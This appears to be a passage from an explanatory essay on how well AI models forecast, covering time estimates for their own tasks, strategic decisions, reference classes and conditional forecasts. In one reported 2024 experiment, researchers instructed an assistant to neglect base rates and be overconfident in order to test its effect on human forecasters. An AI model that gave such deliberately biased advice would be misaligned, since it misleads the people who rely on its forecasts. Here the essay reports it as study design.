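Every model gave lower estimates when the question mentioned a week. People do too, but the effect was usually much larger in the models. Çalıklı and Alhamed attribute the effect partly to anchoring on the 30 hours. The estimate of 150 hours equals five 30-hour weeks, so the models may have been counting weeks instead of adding up the work.

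GPT-4's two medians for the new jobs differ by a factor of almost 27, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of five or more. The study can't show which question gives the better estimate, because it doesn't compare the answers with the hours the jobs actually took. A forecaster who started from the hours that similar features had taken would get roughly the same total in either format, so GPT-4 was probably not doing this in at least one of them.

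The models' estimates also depended on the role they were given. In the main experiment, the prompt made the model a project manager whose developers would do the work. When the prompt instead made it a developer doing everything alone, GPT-4's median answer to the direct question fell from 4,000 hours to 800, Llama's from 2,850 to 1,200 and Gemini's from 1,000 to 300. A manager might add hours for meetings and coordination, but GPT-4's fivefold difference seems too large for eight features.

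These results don't fit the planning fallacy well. On the original job, GPT-4 and Llama gave direct estimates five to nine times higher than the professionals' estimates. A better test would give models the team's records of hours per feature and check whether the gap between the two formats shrinks. It would also use finished jobs, so researchers could score the estimates.

### How long models expect their own work to take

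A model's own tasks are convenient for testing this because researchers can time them. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text, and then ran the tasks. The two leading models gave median estimates that were too high, at 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models gave median estimates that were too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates had no clear relationship to how long the tasks took. The paper's summary gives an overestimate of four to seven times, which applies only to GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

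Ranking tasks by duration was again easier than estimating how long each would take. The models were almost always right about which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi then selected eleven pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two right. It seems to have judged duration by apparent difficulty, which works for most pairs.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on longer work, with 222 tasks ranging from exam questions to programming and automated research. The models worked as agents, able to use tools and carry out many steps. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate run without a time limit. Each of the three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes.

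| Agent | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The overestimates are smaller than GPT-5's, and for Astra and Fable they are modest on average, although individual forecasts are still far off. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones and were not simply giving a standard guess, despite their shared median of 15 minutes. Sol's main problem was that its forecasts were too high overall.

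### Are the models using human times?

One explanation is that models use the wrong reference class. Their training text describes how long people take to write a report or fix a program, but contains much less about how long a particular model takes. Garikaparthi points out that a model can have information about typical human times but has no direct information about its own speed, which also depends on the computer it runs on. A model that took the outside view using human cases would overestimate its own times. This error would be the reverse of the planning fallacy and would result from using a base rate rather than neglecting one.

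The evidence fits a weaker version of this idea, in which models may start from a human time and reduce it too little. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to estimate task times for themselves and for a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer, so the models don't simply report human times as their own. In the main study, Sol overestimated its own times by a factor of about three. If both ratios held for the same tasks, then for a task that actually took it 10 minutes, Sol would forecast about 30 minutes for itself and 90 minutes for a professional.

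Other possible explanations are that a model adds a safety margin, or that it learned from text about older and slower systems. The small open models' low estimates don't show which explanation is right, because they had no clear relationship to the actual times and so probably didn't reflect any reference class.

A good test would use tasks for which the gap between human and model completion times varies. A long essay might take a person three hours and a model one minute, while a program that runs for 20 minutes delays both equally. If the model starts from human times, it should greatly overestimate how long the essay will take, but not the program. Across many tasks, researchers could check whether its forecasts follow human times or its own more closely. They could also run the same model at two speeds and tell it which one applies. Doubling the speed should halve its forecasts for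 tasks that consist only of writing.

The most useful test would give the model its own record, such as how long it took on ten similar tasks. If the error comes from using the wrong reference class, this record should remove most of the error. A control prompt would instead give times from an unrelated system.

Models can use records of how long work took when they have them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a task they had just finished had taken. One agent, Sol, was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it had time stamps and other clues from its session, and by a factor of 5.38 when it didn't. Nobody seems to have tested whether records of earlier tasks also improve forecasts of new ones.

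## How far can strategic decisions rest on AI forecasts?

AI forecasts are most useful for the parts of a strategic decision that resemble tournament questions, such as whether a regulator will approve a merger by June. They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular strategy will succeed, because researchers have scored few forecasts of that kind. In the most informative test so far, which used simulated worlds, models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

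### What tournaments leave out

Suppose a software company is deciding whether to replace one-off sales with subscriptions. Only a few similar companies may have made the switch. The results could take five years to appear and will depend partly on how well the company carries out the plan. If it decides against subscriptions, nobody will find out what would have happened. Organisers of forecasting tournaments avoid questions like this because they need clear outcomes and early deadlines.

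In *Average Treatment Effects and Unique Strategies*, Snyder, Wuebker and Zenger describe strategic decisions as typically one-shot and closely tied to a firm's other choices, and say that a firm can't spread the risk over many of them. An insurer with 10,000 policies can plan for the average outcome, but a company that stakes its future on a 70% chance of success must also be able to survive failure.

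When a company makes few major decisions, it also takes a long time to check how accurate its forecasts are. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability to events that happen half the time. The company would need about 44 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this error at the usual 5% significance threshold. At four major decisions a year, that would take 11 years, and the company will have changed models many times by then.

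In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7% after five minutes of research that cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence and style of reasoning, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

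Even ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI with superforecasters, may be a poor guide to AI's accuracy on strategic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters and other groups about the benchmark in early 2026. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that many respondents thought AI did well on weather, sports and finance, where data are plentiful, but struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters more. Some also objected that the benchmark compares today's AI forecasts with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but these concerns come from the institute's own report.

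AI systems have improved since then. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that in April, superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets. By July, according to *The Copier Line*, the institute was reporting that an AI system had overtaken them on these questions. But the systems can start from a market price when they answer such questions, and no such price exists for a company's own plans.

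*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an earlier system that performed about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions about events relevant to decisions, the system performed slightly worse than the market.

Matching superforecasters also leaves plenty of room for error. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports ForecastBench scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters on the Brier index, where perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster could score 68.9 by assigning a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

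### When the past is a poor guide

Forecasts of AI progress show how past frequencies can mislead. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

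The forecasters' estimate was well above the historical rate, but perhaps still too low. By the start of 2026, people had solved one of the seven problems in about 26 years, a rate that implies about a 2% chance of another solution within six months.

One reading is that base rates fail when the process behind them changes. The formula assumes a constant rate, but AI had made solutions more frequent. If the number of events doubles every year, next year will have roughly as many as the previous ten years combined, so a forecaster who uses the ten-year average will expect only about a tenth of the true number.

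On another reading, the forecasters used the wrong reference class. They could have asked how quickly AI had gone from failing at a type of problem to solving it, instead of how often anyone had solved a Millennium Problem. The outside view would then still work, provided that the reference class reflected AI's improvement. But this is easier to see in hindsight. In early summer, a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that progress on easier problems would extend to the hardest ones.

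A simulation supports the second reading, at least where complete histories of similar cases exist. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, at turn 60 and asked 24 models to forecast each game from a written report. They also ran each game to turn 210 a thousand times, so they knew how likely each outcome was.

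The models expected too little growth. For quantities 150 turns ahead, they had to name a value that the outcome would exceed at most 25% of the time, but outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time on average. Most quantities grow strongly after turn 60, which the report on a single game couldn't show directly. A simple program that added the average change in other games had an error of 0.070, against 0.402 for the best model. The program had information that the models lacked, but a reference class is meant to provide such information, because growth that looks surprising in one game may be normal across many complete games.

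Lee and colleagues found the same error in real data. When models forecast measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962, the actual number of cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the same kind of upper estimate 82% of the time. For AI progress, however, the only complete histories to consult are those of earlier technologies, which may be too different to be useful.

Alexander reports that some experts think there is nothing to explain. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 5% will happen one time in twenty, and a critic who collects only the ones that happened will make any forecaster look bad. The Riemann result alone is modest evidence. It makes a rival who said 30% six times as credible as before, relative to the forecasters who said 5%.

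Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than a single error, since a well-calibrated forecaster should sometimes overestimate progress. But many forecasts about AI depend on the same underlying speed of progress, so one fast year can make them all too low, and ten such misses may be little more evidence of bias than one. Settling whether the forecasts are biased would require collecting all those made over several years, including the ones that were too high.

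Astral Codex Ten adds that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. The experts' knowledge of the field may have helped them notice that the old base rates no longer applied. But they may simply have expected fast progress all along, which would look like skill in any period when progress was fast.

Raising every low forecast would be a poor remedy. Lee and colleagues also tested rare events, such as disasters in a simulated city. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

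### Forecasting the effect of a choice

A strategist usually wants a conditional forecast of whether Y will happen if we do X. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

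Lee and colleagues' Freeciv test shows where current models go wrong. After each model made a forecast, the researchers told it one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation would lose three cities, and asked it to forecast again. They could calculate the right answer by counting only the continuations of the game in which the fact was true.

When a new fact changed the right answer by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that the new forecasts were, on average, no more accurate than the old ones.

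| Forecast after the new fact | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 25 points |
| Correct original probability, ignoring the fact | 12 points |

The last row shows that a forecaster who started with the right probability and ignored the news would have done much better than the models, so most of the models' error came from a poor starting probability. Getting the base rate right therefore matters for conditional forecasts too. The models used their lowest reasoning settings and saw only a partial description of each game, so current systems with full research tools might do better.

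Models did better when the prompt explained how the intervention would work. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic and told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic formula that used the same information. A company that changes its prices has no such formula and no agreed description of how customers will react.

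Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes even if their policies did no harm, because a weak economy might cause them to win and then continue.

The same problem arises with reference classes in business. Suppose 100 companies face a new competitor, and 50 are strong and 50 are weak. Whatever they charge, 80% of the strong companies and 40% of the weak ones keep their market share. If 10 strong companies and 40 weak ones cut their prices, 48% of those 50 keep their share, compared with 72% of the other 50. Both base rates are accurate, but cutting prices has no effect on whether a company keeps its share.

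A forecaster can correct for this by comparing strong companies with strong ones and weak with weak. Alexander suggests that AI could do this for many factors at once, since ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to handle but easy for a model. But most of those combinations would contain no past cases, which is the reference class problem again, and the forecaster may not know every factor that matters. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

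Commercial systems already offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. Users of other systems can check consistency themselves. If a model gives a 30% chance that a regulator will approve a product, a 60% chance of meeting the sales target with approval and a 50% chance without it, the overall chance of meeting the target must be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50%, or 53%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though numbers that pass this check can also be wrong.

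### Does strategy need a new theory?

Some management scholars think that strategy is not mainly about forecasting. Felin and Zenger (2017), in *What Sets Breakthrough Strategies Apart*, argue that innovative strategies depend more on "novel, well-reasoned theories" than on numbers. Teppo Felin applies the argument to AI in his contribution to a published debate, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). He argues that a company gains an advantage by seeing value where others don't, whereas a model learns from what people have already tried and written, so it will favour plans that resemble past successes. In his view, a strategist instead needs a theory of what would cause a new kind of success, and that theory also determines which facts are relevant.

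Felin illustrates this with a thought experiment he developed with Matthias Holweg. A language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633 would have answered that Galileo was wrong to think the Earth goes round the Sun, because almost every text contradicted him.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the same journal issue, divides strategic questions into four levels. The last column of the table adds the kind of evidence available on AI forecasts at each level.

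| Question | Example | Evidence on AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if X continues? | Adjusting stock to expected demand | Many scored tournament forecasts |
| What happens if we do X? | Spending more on marketing | A few simulations |
| What would happen if we did Y instead? | Copying a business model from another industry | Almost none |
| What would make Z possible? | Inventing a new kind of product | Partial tests, such as ranking new ventures |

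Felin and Zenger's objection applies mainly to the last level. As evidence, Felin cites Bonelli's study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. They became better at choosing companies that resembled past successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that occasionally succeed on a huge scale. This supports the objection, although such tools differ from language models that can read a business plan and search for evidence. In Csaszar and colleagues' Kickstarter tournament, several language models ranked the runaway success among their top five, but one success among 30 consumer products can't settle the matter either.

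Felin's broader claim, that a model can't reason beyond the patterns in its training data, is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results on open mathematical problems. But a proof is easier to check than a company's theory, which may take years and a lot of money to test. In the same debate, Felipe Csaszar argues that AI will learn strategy only if researchers find ways to score strategies. He points out that people, too, learn only from past experience.

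Galileo's case is a weak argument against base rates, because he is famous for having been right. A fair test would include all the unorthodox theories of his time, most of which nobody remembers. Likewise, many leaders of the failed projects in a reference class probably had a convincing theory of why theirs would be different. Kahneman's textbook team surely had reasons for optimism too.

Evidence for a theory can still justify departing from the base rate. Suppose 2% of companies that try to create a new market succeed, and a customer trial of the theory behind the plan is ten times as likely to go well at a company that will succeed as at one that will fail. After a successful trial, the odds of success rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of 17%. A plan that would return 20 times its cost is then worth considering, although it will probably fail. Strategists can use the theory to decide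 what to try and test, and the base rate to judge how strong the test results need to be.

Felin cites research by Gius in which disagreement among the judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success. An AI system that reports only the average of its runs hides any disagreement between them, which could be useful evidence, so a strategist should look at the separate forecasts and the reasons behind them.

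### An experiment with good and bad advice

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how people decide what to do with a forecast. They ran the study in November 2023 with 991 people and GPT-4-Turbo, which had no internet access and is now several generations old.

Each person forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of commercial flights in operation. One group could consult an assistant told to start from reference classes, adjust for the case and give a range. Another group had the same model, but told to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group had a much weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

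The table shows each group's error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error, five questions | Median forecast, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, both assistants helped, and the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The five-question columns leave out the question about the bitcoin network's computing power, which some people seem to have confused with bitcoin's price. Without it, the good assistant did better than the biased one (p = 0.02). But the researchers had not planned to leave it out, so this result needs confirming.

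When the two assistants answered the six questions without a person involved, the good one came closer to the truth on all of them. Its estimate of the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea was 20% too high, while the biased assistant's was 471% too high. Yet people with the biased assistant were more accurate than people with the good one on three of the six questions, so they evidently didn't just copy its answers.

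The biased assistant may have helped by showing people roughly how large the answer should be. Even a poor estimate can prevent wild guesses, which greatly affect the average error but have little effect on the median. The last column fits this explanation, since the median forecast of the group with the biased assistant was less accurate than the control group's. An organisation that already combines its staff's estimates may therefore gain little from a biased assistant and could lose accuracy, because the bias pushes everyone in the same direction.

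Better forecasts from staff who use an assistant don't prove that its advice is sound, so the assistant's own forecasts need a separate score. Because the biased assistant was also overconfident, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from base rates. It also had no group without AI.

### Checks before relying on a forecast

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. If a project costs £1 million and would bring in £4 million if it succeeds, it breaks even at a 25% chance of success. Forecasts of 50% and 70% both favour going ahead, but forecasts of 20% and 30% lead to opposite choices. Calculating the break-even probability first shows how much checking of the forecast is worthwhile.

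It also helps to ask for several reference classes, with the number of cases and a source for each. A reader who saw two classes could have noticed that o3 had chosen the wrong one for the egg recall. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* found that asking for several classes did little for accuracy by itself, so the main benefit is that a person can check them. If every plausible class gives a chance above the break-even point, the decision is the same whichever one is used.

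The base rate should come before the details of the case. A user can first ask, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the case, how often governments carry out tariff threats or how often companies of a certain size succeed in a new country, and record the answer. In Karkar and Chopra's tariff example, a recorded base rate would have let a user see how far the headlines had moved the forecast and ask whether they were strong enough evidence for that change. Putting the figures first also seems to have made Claude more consistent in Vitali and Banaji's hospital task.

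A user can test how stable a forecast is by changing the company's name, adding an uninformative paragraph about its founder, or asking for the chance of failure instead of success. None of these changes should alter the implied chance of success. Jessica Hullman warns in the debate on strategy that irrelevant details can distract language models when the context is noisy, and PaLM 2 gave inconsistent answers when questions were reversed. If the user runs each version several times and the versions differ by more than repeated runs of the same prompt do, the change is probably affecting the forecast.

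A scored record shows whether the forecasts can be trusted in the organisation's own field. Major decisions are too rare to provide one, but each depends on smaller events that resolve within months, such as whether a supplier delivers on time or a trial reaches its target. A team could collect 44 such forecasts in a year. It should compare the system's Brier score with the score from using base rates alone, and its average forecast with the share of events that happened. The record would reveal errors like ChatGPT's sixfold overestimate of how many conjectures it would solve, and recalibration could then reduce them. Poor results on these smaller questions would be a clear warning against relying on the system for major decisions, though good results wouldn't guarantee accuracy on larger questions.

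The record should also include decision-makers' own forecasts, written before they see the model's. Harford argues that forecasting is valuable in itself because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. Writing their forecasts first preserves some of that process and lets them check later whether they improved on the model when they overruled it.

People should also decide which kinds of question they will trust a system on before they see its answers. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal his own movement was spending heavily on. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He concluded that the question was probably beyond the systems' competence, but admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. He may be right about the systems'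 limits, and even a small chance of such a valuable treaty could justify the spending. But anyone who judges a system's competence only after seeing its forecast can dismiss any base rate they dislike.
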